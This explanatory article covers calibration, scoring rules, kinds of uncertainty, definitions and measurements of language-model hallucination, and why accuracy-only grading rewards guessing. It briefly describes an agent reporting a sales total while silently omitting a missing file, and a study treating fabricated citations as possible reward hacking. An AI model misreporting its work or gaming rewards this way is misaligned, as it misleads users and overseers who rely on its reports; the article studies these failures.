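# Uncertainty failures in machine learning: fabrication, distribution shift, manipulation by users, and predictions that change their outcomes

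## How a model states uncertainty and how the statement is checked

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning concerned with how confident a model is in its outputs and how far that confidence should be relied on. A model may state a probability, such as an 80% chance of rain, or give an answer without qualification, which readers then take as certain. Either form can mislead, as four cases show. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) recounts an exchange in which ChatGPT named the fastest marine mammal as the peregrine falcon, then the sailfish, then the falcon again. A self-driving car trained on San Francisco roads meets snow for the first time in a Boston winter. A loan applicant who has heard that a credit model rewards low card balances moves a debt onto a relative's card the week before applying. A navigation app forecasts a jam on a bridge, so drivers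 take the tunnel and the bridge stays clear.

In the falcon case, the model lacked the knowledge. In the other cases, the world had changed, a person had manipulated the input, or the forecast had changed the outcome. Two recurring questions are whether these failures are all the same problem and whether it gets worse as models become more capable.

### From an input to a probability

A predictive model is a function that takes an input x (a scan, a loan application, a question) and returns a guess about an unknown outcome y. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, describe the standard setup. Inputs and outcomes come from an unknown joint distribution P(X, Y). The designer picks a family of candidate functions and a loss l, which measures how bad a guess is. Training aims to find the function f in that family with the lowest risk, R(f)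 = E[l(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over the unknown distribution. In practice, training uses the average loss on a finite set of examples instead.

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of classes, and a probabilistic classifier returns a probability for each class. Most neural networks first compute a raw score per class, the logit, and then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits ℓ into positive numbers that sum to one:

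P(y = k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always sum to 100%, even when the input belongs to none of the classes. Rudner and Toner describe a model that reads handwritten zip codes and encounters a bug splattered across the page. It must divide the 100% among the digits 0 to 9 because it has no "none of the above" class. Adding one would not help much, since developers rarely have data covering everything that might belong in it.

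A language model does the same thing with a much longer list. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as fact. If asked for the capital of France, a model might put 60% on "Paris" as its first word, 25% on "It's" and 15% on "The". All three openings can lead to the right answer, so the other 40% reflects uncertainty about how to begin the sentence. A language model can also write out a confidence, such as "I am about 90% sure", but it generates that phrase like any other text, and nothing in the mechanism forces the phrase to agree with the token probabilities.

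Developers train such models in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns more probability to the token that came next. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks, for instance by making it more likely to give answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Developers increasingly rely on post-training to improve capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of the same name. The difference between the stages matters for confidence because pretraining scores the probability the model assigns, while post-training often scores only the finished answer.

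### Calibration and sharpness

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% are true. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so one wrong answer at 80% is no evidence of a fault, since one in five such answers should be wrong. A stricter ideal would be the right probability for each particular input, but *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) points out that nobody can check this without several examples of exactly the same input. The usual check therefore groups all the cases with roughly the same stated probability and counts how many are true.

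Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives a small example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated chance and the observed frequency, with each row weighted by its number of forecasts. Here it is 5/64, or about 8 percentage points. With so few cases per row, some of that error is luck, but the gap in the top row is not, because even one event contradicts a stated chance of zero.

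A forecaster can pass this check and still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the years, but the forecasts never help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. They only repeat the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, so they lack sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as the concentration of the forecast distributions. For a yes-or-no event, sharper forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

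One simulation shows how little a calibration check alone can reveal. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, and then an outcome from a distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean zero and variance 2. A standard calibration test plots a histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, and a flat histogram counts as a pass. Both forecasters passed, and two others with built-in biases produced nearly flat histograms.

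### Proper scoring rules

One number can penalise both faults. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that weather forecasters would "play the system", announcing whatever earned the best mark in place of what they believed. His remedy was to square the error. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. (Brier's own version also adds the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every number.)

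A little algebra shows why squaring works. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't control q(1 − q), and the remaining term is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster does best by stating their true probability. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. With the absolute error |p − y|, the expected penalty is linear in p, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by announcing 100%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that right-or-wrong marking is proper but not strictly proper, because the mark depends only on which side of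 50% a forecast is on, so 51% and 99% get the same mark.

The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The penalty is 0.22 if the outcome was given 80%, 4.6 if it was given 1%, and infinite if it was given 0%.

Suppose two models each get 8 of 10 answers right, but one gives 80% confidence for every answer and the other gives 99%. The first model's Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16, and the second's is (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²)/10 ≈ 0.196.

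| Confidence on every answer | Correct | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 8 of 10 | 0.196 | 0.93 |

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, but one always claims 80% confidence and the other 99%. The second model's Brier score is about a fifth worse, and its log loss is nearly double. If it claimed 100%, its Brier score would be 0.20 and its log loss infinite. The choice of rule depends on how harmful overconfidence is, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that strictly proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. For example, a model that is right 99 times in 100 and always claims 100% has a better Brier score than an equally accurate model that always claims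 70% (0.01 against 0.094), but its one error makes its log loss infinite.

The 80% model is calibrated, but it states its overall accuracy for every answer, so its confidence doesn't show which two answers are wrong. A forecaster that always states the base rate p gets a Brier score (BS) of p(1 − p), which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Weather researchers therefore report a skill score, which *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) gives as 1 − BS/(p(1 − p)). The 80% model has a skill of zero. Brier's original ten forecasts, for a period in which it rained 3 times in 10, have a skill of about 0.55.

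Kolassa splits the score further, into a penalty for miscalibration, a reduction for telling cases apart and a term for the difficulty of the task. For the 64 forecasts in the table above, the sum is 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249, or about 0.199 using the unrounded terms. Perfect recalibration would lower the score only to about 0.188. Most of the remaining loss comes from cases that the forecasts fail to separate.

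Classifiers and language models usually train on the log loss, but this does not guarantee that they are calibrated. The log loss is strictly proper, which means that the true probabilities minimise its average over the true distribution, but training minimises it over a finite sample. A network large enough to memorise its examples can lower its training loss by pushing the probability of each correct label towards 100%, which makes it overconfident on new examples. Rudner and Toner therefore caution that a softmax score of 99.9% need not be more reliable than one of 95%.

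### Chance and ignorance

The same stated probability can rest on different grounds. A 50% chance of heads is the right forecast for a fair coin and will remain so. It is also sensible for a stranger's coin that might favour either side, but partly because the forecaster knows nothing about the coin. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the unfamiliar coin to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce.

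Suppose each coin now lands heads 8 times in 10 flips. The forecast for the fair coin remains 50%. For the unknown coin, Bayes' rule gives (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75% if every bias seemed equally plausible at the start. A thousand flips would show the unknown coin's bias almost exactly, leaving little uncertainty beyond the chance in the next flip.

Researchers often use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, to quantify the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A 50% forecast has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin known to be fair, all of it is aleatoric. For a coin of unknown bias that has not yet been flipped, the popular formula counts the average entropy over all possible biases, 0.72 bits, as aleatoric and the remaining 0.28 as epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects that such figures only estimate how much uncertainty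 would remain after more data, and can be badly wrong. For the unknown coin, the formula gives 0.72 bits, but the amount that would remain is 0 bits if the coin has two heads and 1 bit if it is fair.

Statisticians make a more basic objection: some sources of uncertainty fit neither class. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) begins with unrecorded variables. For example, half of a group of patients who look identical in the data might carry a gene that raises their risk of an illness from 10% to 90%. Without the gene in the data, a model can do no better than predict a 50% risk for every patient, which leaves a variance of 0.25. If the data include the gene, the variance falls to 0.09. Adding more patients would not remove the difference of 0.16, but recording the gene would, so whether that uncertainty is "reducible" depends on whether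 "more data" can mean more variables as well as more patients.

Label errors are just as hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. If annotators mislabel 10% of cases at random and a disease has a true rate of 2%, the rate in the labels is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6%, and a larger sample does not correct it. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the true variance of y given x and call everything else epistemic, which makes this error epistemic. Dietterich's working definition makes it aleatoric, because it counts as epistemic only the uncertainty that more data with the same features and labelling process would remove.

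Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is still useful for deciding what to do next. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling cases with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random ones, while labelling cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. But neither figure covers the bug on the zip code. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) proposes a third category for that, "ontological" uncertainty, about whether the variables, classes and family of models are adequate.

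### What a stated confidence takes for granted

All these checks compare probabilities with outcomes in existing data. Relying on the results when the model is in use requires four assumptions.

1. The model can express ignorance. It needs some output that means "I don't know", and training that makes this output likely when it applies. A common device, which Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, is to answer only when the highest class probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise to abstain. This works only as well as the probability does, and the zip code reader can give a bug 99%.

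2. Test cases resemble training cases. The usual formal version is exchangeability: one could shuffle the training, calibration and test cases together without changing their joint distribution, so that a case's place in the order carries no information. If nine past errors and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the next has exactly a one in ten chance of being the largest. Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the true one, builds on this argument. Snow in Boston breaks it.

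3. Nobody picks inputs against the model. Low card balances may have predicted repayment among people who had no idea that anyone was looking at them. Once applicants arrange their balances to suit the model, the same number stands for something else.

4. The outcome ignores the prediction. Gruber and colleagues list, among the hazards of putting a model to use, that its predictions may change how people behave. The ordinary test on held-out data cannot detect this, because the outcomes in the file date from before the model issued any forecast. The navigation app could be perfectly calibrated on last year's traffic and wrong about the bridge every time it publishes a warning.

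## What counts as confident fabrication and how often it is found

A confident fabrication is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact when it lacks the knowledge. Most people call it a hallucination. Suppose a user asks when a small harbour lighthouse entered service, and a model with no information about it answers "1874". If the year is wrong, the answer is a fabrication. Neither "I don't know" nor a wrong year offered as a guess would be one.

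In everyday use, people often call any wrong output from a language model a "hallucination". Some of these outputs look just like fabrications to a reader but have different causes, so they need different remedies.

A model that has the right year but subtracts wrongly when working out the lighthouse's age has made an ordinary mistake. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes such reasoning errors from hallucination, along with errors from stale or skewed training data, because they involve different abilities.

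A popular misconception is a false claim that the model learned from its training text. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) gives the example of the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, which a model might repeat confidently if it appears often enough in the training data. Better training text would help with such errors. In the lighthouse example, the model has no text to repeat, true or false, so it should abstain.

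A model that fabricates a date is not lying, because a liar believes one thing and says another in order to deceive, and the model has no true date to hide. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a similar philosophical objection to the word "hallucination". The term comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. According to the objection, the model does not misperceive anything but is indifferent to truth.

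An unfaithful summary misstates a document the user supplied. The model had the information, so missing knowledge does not explain the error.

### Errors of fact, errors of faithfulness and bad citations

Researchers commonly separate factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with a given source. The older definition of hallucination is about faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it, in the standard wording, as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

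An output can be faithful to its source but false. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes an experiment with more than a million prompts and nine leading language models, which found that models can repeat false medical claims when these appear in realistic hospital notes. An output can also be unfaithful because it adds something true that the source doesn't contain. For example, a patient's notes might mention the blood thinner warfarin, and the summary might add that people on warfarin need regular blood tests.

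Whether either output counts as a hallucination depends on the standard of comparison. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that anyone using the word should first specify a reference world (what counts as true), the inputs the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between them. A model that repeats the false claim in the hospital notes is correct if the reference world is the notes, but wrong if it is medical knowledge.

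A source cited by a model may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. Fan and colleagues illustrate the second case with a statement that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it describes questions whose answers must not change over time, so only someone who reads it would notice the error.

A model's answer may be right even when its citation is wrong. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports on CiteVQA, a test from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. Models had to answer each question and mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that held the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone, but 59 when the citation also had to be correct.

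### Why an exact definition is hard

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination, and the disagreement affects their results. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, but finds that only 35% of recent hallucination papers at five major conferences define it that way. It also re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two language models and found that they mostly measured expressed uncertainty, giving higher hallucination scores to responses like "I don't know" than to confident errors. A developer who relied on such a score could penalise answers that admit ignorance.

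The condition that the model "lacks the knowledge" is also hard to check, because outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. Fan and colleagues discuss an earlier benchmark, HalluLens, which builds its questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most leading models have trained on it. But a model may have learned a different version of a fact elsewhere, so an answer that conflicts with Wikipedia may still match the training data. Fan and colleagues instead make the model cite a source for each factual claim, then check the source. Anyone with access to the sources can do this check without knowing what the model trained on, though a model may know a fact and still cite the wrong paper for it.

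### Borderline cases

Suppose an employee asks what "RVTC" means in an old memo, and a model that has never encountered the abbreviation answers "Regional Vendor Transition Committee". If that is wrong, it is a fabrication, even though the model drew on real knowledge of how companies name committees. That knowledge makes the answer plausible but doesn't establish what the letters mean in this memo. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes a similar problem in a study where a single made-up medical term could trigger a detailed, decisive answer based on fiction. A short safety reminder in the prompt cut such errors nearly in half.

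If the committee did have that name, the answer is true and so is not a fabrication, although the model produced it in the same way. Counting false answers therefore misses some guesses. A model that guesses blindly among four equally likely answers will be right about 25 times in 100, so the count will include only about 75 of the 100 guesses. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more guesses the count misses. Checking citations catches some of these lucky guesses, since a true claim still fails the check if its source does not support it.

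A hedged falsehood, such as "it may have been 1874, but I'm not certain", is not a confident fabrication. The boundary is a matter of degree, though, because "I'm 95% sure it was 1874" also expresses some doubt. For answers like this, calibration is a better test than the definition. If only 40 of 100 answers given with 95% confidence are right, the model is badly overconfident. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" does not count as a hedge, because it appears under every answer, however reliable.

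An agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose an agent has to add up sales from twelve regional files but gets an error message because one is missing. It reports the total of the other eleven without mentioning the gap, and the user takes that total as complete. This is a serious reporting failure, but it is not a fabrication by the definition above, because the agent knew about the missing file and every sentence in its report may be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* could support classifying the report as a hallucination. It locates hallucination in the world that an output implies, and its examples include an agent whose reference world is its software environment. Here, giving the total without qualification implies that all twelve files were there.

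### How HalluHard checks answers

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, a benchmark that tests models in conversations where fabrication is likely and harmful. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30. The papers and guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so that they could have been in the models' training data.

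A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes two follow-up questions, for three turns in total. Except in coding, every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

An automated judge first extracts individual claims and their citations from an answer, leaving out hedges and admissions of uncertainty. It then searches the web, opens the full text of sources where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, and partial support counts as failure.

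Code rarely has citations, so for code the judge checks the whole response for packages, installation commands or functions that do not exist. One example is a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, because pandas is a real data library but has no function with that name. A response with even one such invention fails.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based fields and all 200 in coding. They took up to five claims from each response, for at most 1,500 claims per field. In a check on ten research responses, the judge agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 97% of verdicts about whether the source existed and 88% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The judge erred both by requiring the source's exact wording and by accepting matches that were too loose.

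### What HalluHard found

The models all came out between August and December 2025. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of responses for coding, that the judge marked as hallucinated, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
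| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 87 | 86 | 37 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Larger models did better. The average fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 72% for GPT-5, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its family, to 60% for Opus, the most capable. Most of the improvement was in law and coding. In medicine, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

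Letting a model reason before answering helped some models but not others. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions fell from 46% without reasoning to 29% at the lowest reasoning setting, but was 34% at the medium setting and 26% at the highest. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 77% and its non-reasoning model 76%. Fan and colleagues point out that models which reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims and references, which creates more opportunities for error.

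Web search cut the average rate from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 60% to 30% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in law and Opus 4.5's in coding were two or three points higher with search, but differences that small could be chance with samples of this size.

On research questions, search cut reference failures by about four fifths for both models. Content failures fell by only 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and by 65% for Opus. Part of even that improvement came from better references, because the judge normally marks the content as unsupported when it cannot verify the source. Since a claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails, subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

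| Research questions | All hallucinated claims | Source missing or miscited | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, almost all of the improvement came from better references. The share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them barely changed, whereas for Claude Opus it halved. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages. A user who checks only that each citation exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

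The "missing or miscited" column includes real papers with citation errors as well as invented papers. In one case the judge rejected a real physics article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645.

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (20%) in later turns. Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256 (4%), so other causes may also contribute, such as follow-up questions that ask for finer detail. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation as requests narrowed from building something to smaller tasks, such as fixing one function.

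A separate experiment used 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some of the art and research questions were about invented works, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented works and to answer wrongly about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains just enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess. The abstentions on invented works fit poorly with the Mount Sinai result, where an invented term was enough to produce a confident answer, so the wording of the question or the choice of models probably matters too.

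HalluHard's rates do not measure how often a model fabricates in ordinary use. The benchmark deliberately covers difficult subjects, and its instruction to cite everything makes a model without search recall bibliographic details that most users never request. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family's rate was as low as about 1% without web access. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on facts from his own biography and found no hallucinations from the GPT-5 family or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same GPT-5 models averaged between 65% and 85% on HalluHard. Such scores are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but none of them measures a model's overall hallucination rate.

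### Errors in a hospital tool

Studies of deployed tools use cases from ordinary work, which avoids the problem of hand-picked questions. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, as used in a seven-hospital system. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual units. Across 671 of the summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated, or about 7 of the 60 units in an average summary.

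The estimate depends heavily on the detector, which Bodanki and colleagues developed on 30 summaries and validated on only five. In those five, it agreed with physicians on 97% of 295 units. If its error rate was 3% throughout, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% (if every error was a false alarm) to about 15% (if every error was a miss). Five summaries are too few to establish that the 3% holds for the other 671. The estimate also doesn't show how many errors in the summaries could have harmed a patient.

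A summary could also leave out something important without inventing anything, because the tool used an average of just 5.8% of the available notes. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 38% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. This does not prove that either version was false, since two accurate summaries can select different facts, but a doctor's view of a patient could depend on which version appeared.

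In the same evaluation, 98% of surveyed clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 46% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Their caution seems justified by a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, which tested another AI tool in Epic's records software on 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet the attending physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

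## Why language models guess when they do not know

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted to not knowing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such answers are an ordinary result of how developers train and test language models. The paper appeared in *Nature* and comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Its argument has five steps:

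1. Pretraining makes a model match the statistics of its training text, which leaves it roughly calibrated.
2. A calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from false ones of the same kind will write false ones.
3. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot recognise the true one unless it has seen it.
4. Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.
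5. Developers choose and tune models by those tests, so the guessing survives.

The first three steps are mathematics and the last two concern incentives.

### Judging statements and writing them

The mathematics begins with an easier task than writing. Suppose a model sees a mixture of plausible statements, half of them true ones from its training distribution and half errors picked at random, and has to decide for each whether it is valid. Any language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues treat a text as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

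error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration. The theorem assumes error-free training text. Real training text contains many errors, which should raise the error rate further.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each misjudgement adds to the error rate in the two tasks. If the model accepts an error as valid, it writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, but the same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task. If the model rejects valid texts, it gives them low probabilities although they occur in the training data. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on its low-probability texts as the training data does. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the total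 goes to errors.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the judging task, so its misclassification rate is 50%. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it writes a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

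The correction |V|/|E| is small here because there are many possible wrong dates. For a true-or-false question, it equals 1 and makes the bound useless, so the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The other correction, δ, measures how much the model's output and the training text differ in their share of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make the two shares equal. If the model gave those texts too little probability overall, scaling up their probabilities would lower the training loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has a δ near zero. This is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns how often texts occur and doesn't constrain any confidence the model states in its output.

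The theorem allows a model that never fabricates, as long as that model predicts its training text poorly. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, but it puts all its probability on a phrase that the training text uses much less often. If the training text always gives the date, δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero, so the model doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Facts that appear only once

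Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it. Arbitrary facts lack such patterns, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about the research, compares predicting them to sorting photographs of pets by birthday. Any software would fail at this because nothing in the picture reveals the date.

How many errors this causes depends on how often the model encounters a fact that was not in its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next observation is new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose a training text contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two local people's. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention is of a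 new person's birthday is 20%. The estimate works because, if one of the ten mentions is removed at random, the chance that its person appears nowhere in the other nine is exactly 20%, since this happens only for the two local people. If the mentions are exchangeable, the next one has about the same chance of being new.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models, and the *Nature* paper extends their result to prompts and abstentions. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

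error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for bad luck in the sample, since the count of singletons may misjudge the unseen share. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where this term starts as 6 ln(300N)/√N. As 6 ln 300 is about 34.2, the published 35 is a rounding up.

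Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 364 wrong dates per person, the full formula gives less than that:

| Training examples | Singleton rate | 2/364 | Sampling term | Lower bound before δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.903 | −0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
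| 100 million | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

With 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it gives no information. It rises above zero at about 330,000 examples and reaches 18% at 100 million. Any miscalibration lowers the bound. The paper also describes a calibrated method that nearly matches the bound. The method memorises every answer in the training text. For unseen people, it abstains at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

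These percentages apply when questions, including those about famous people's birthdays, come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it fails, for example when users ask about more obscure people.

### Why invented references do not fit

Almost every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is near zero and the theorem does not predict errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. However, invented references are among the best-known fabrications, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting made-up precedents. By the same reasoning, invented books and articles should be rare too. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors publish to be noticed, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, an institutional web page and several indexes.

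This doesn't refute the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but something else must be producing the errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is a poor fit for the task, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They illustrate the problem with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no information about whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Neither paper tests whether limited capacity explains invented references, so that explanation remains a guess.

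Naboulsi (2026) examined post-training as another possible cause in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The study put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, saved at successive stages of training. On questions about real but little-cited works, the rate of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% straight after pretraining to 56.7% at the last stage. Across all the questions, asking for at least two citations raised the rate from 34% to 74% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9% to 0.8% in models that had only been pretrained.

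However, the pretrained models rarely cited anything, so their results do not reflect caution. One gave a citation in 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for its post-trained version. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the incentive to guess is strongest, but the results did not show this. The study concludes that rewards for looking well sourced may be a cause, but that the models may just be following instructions when users ask for citations.

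### How tests reward guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." Under this scoring, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

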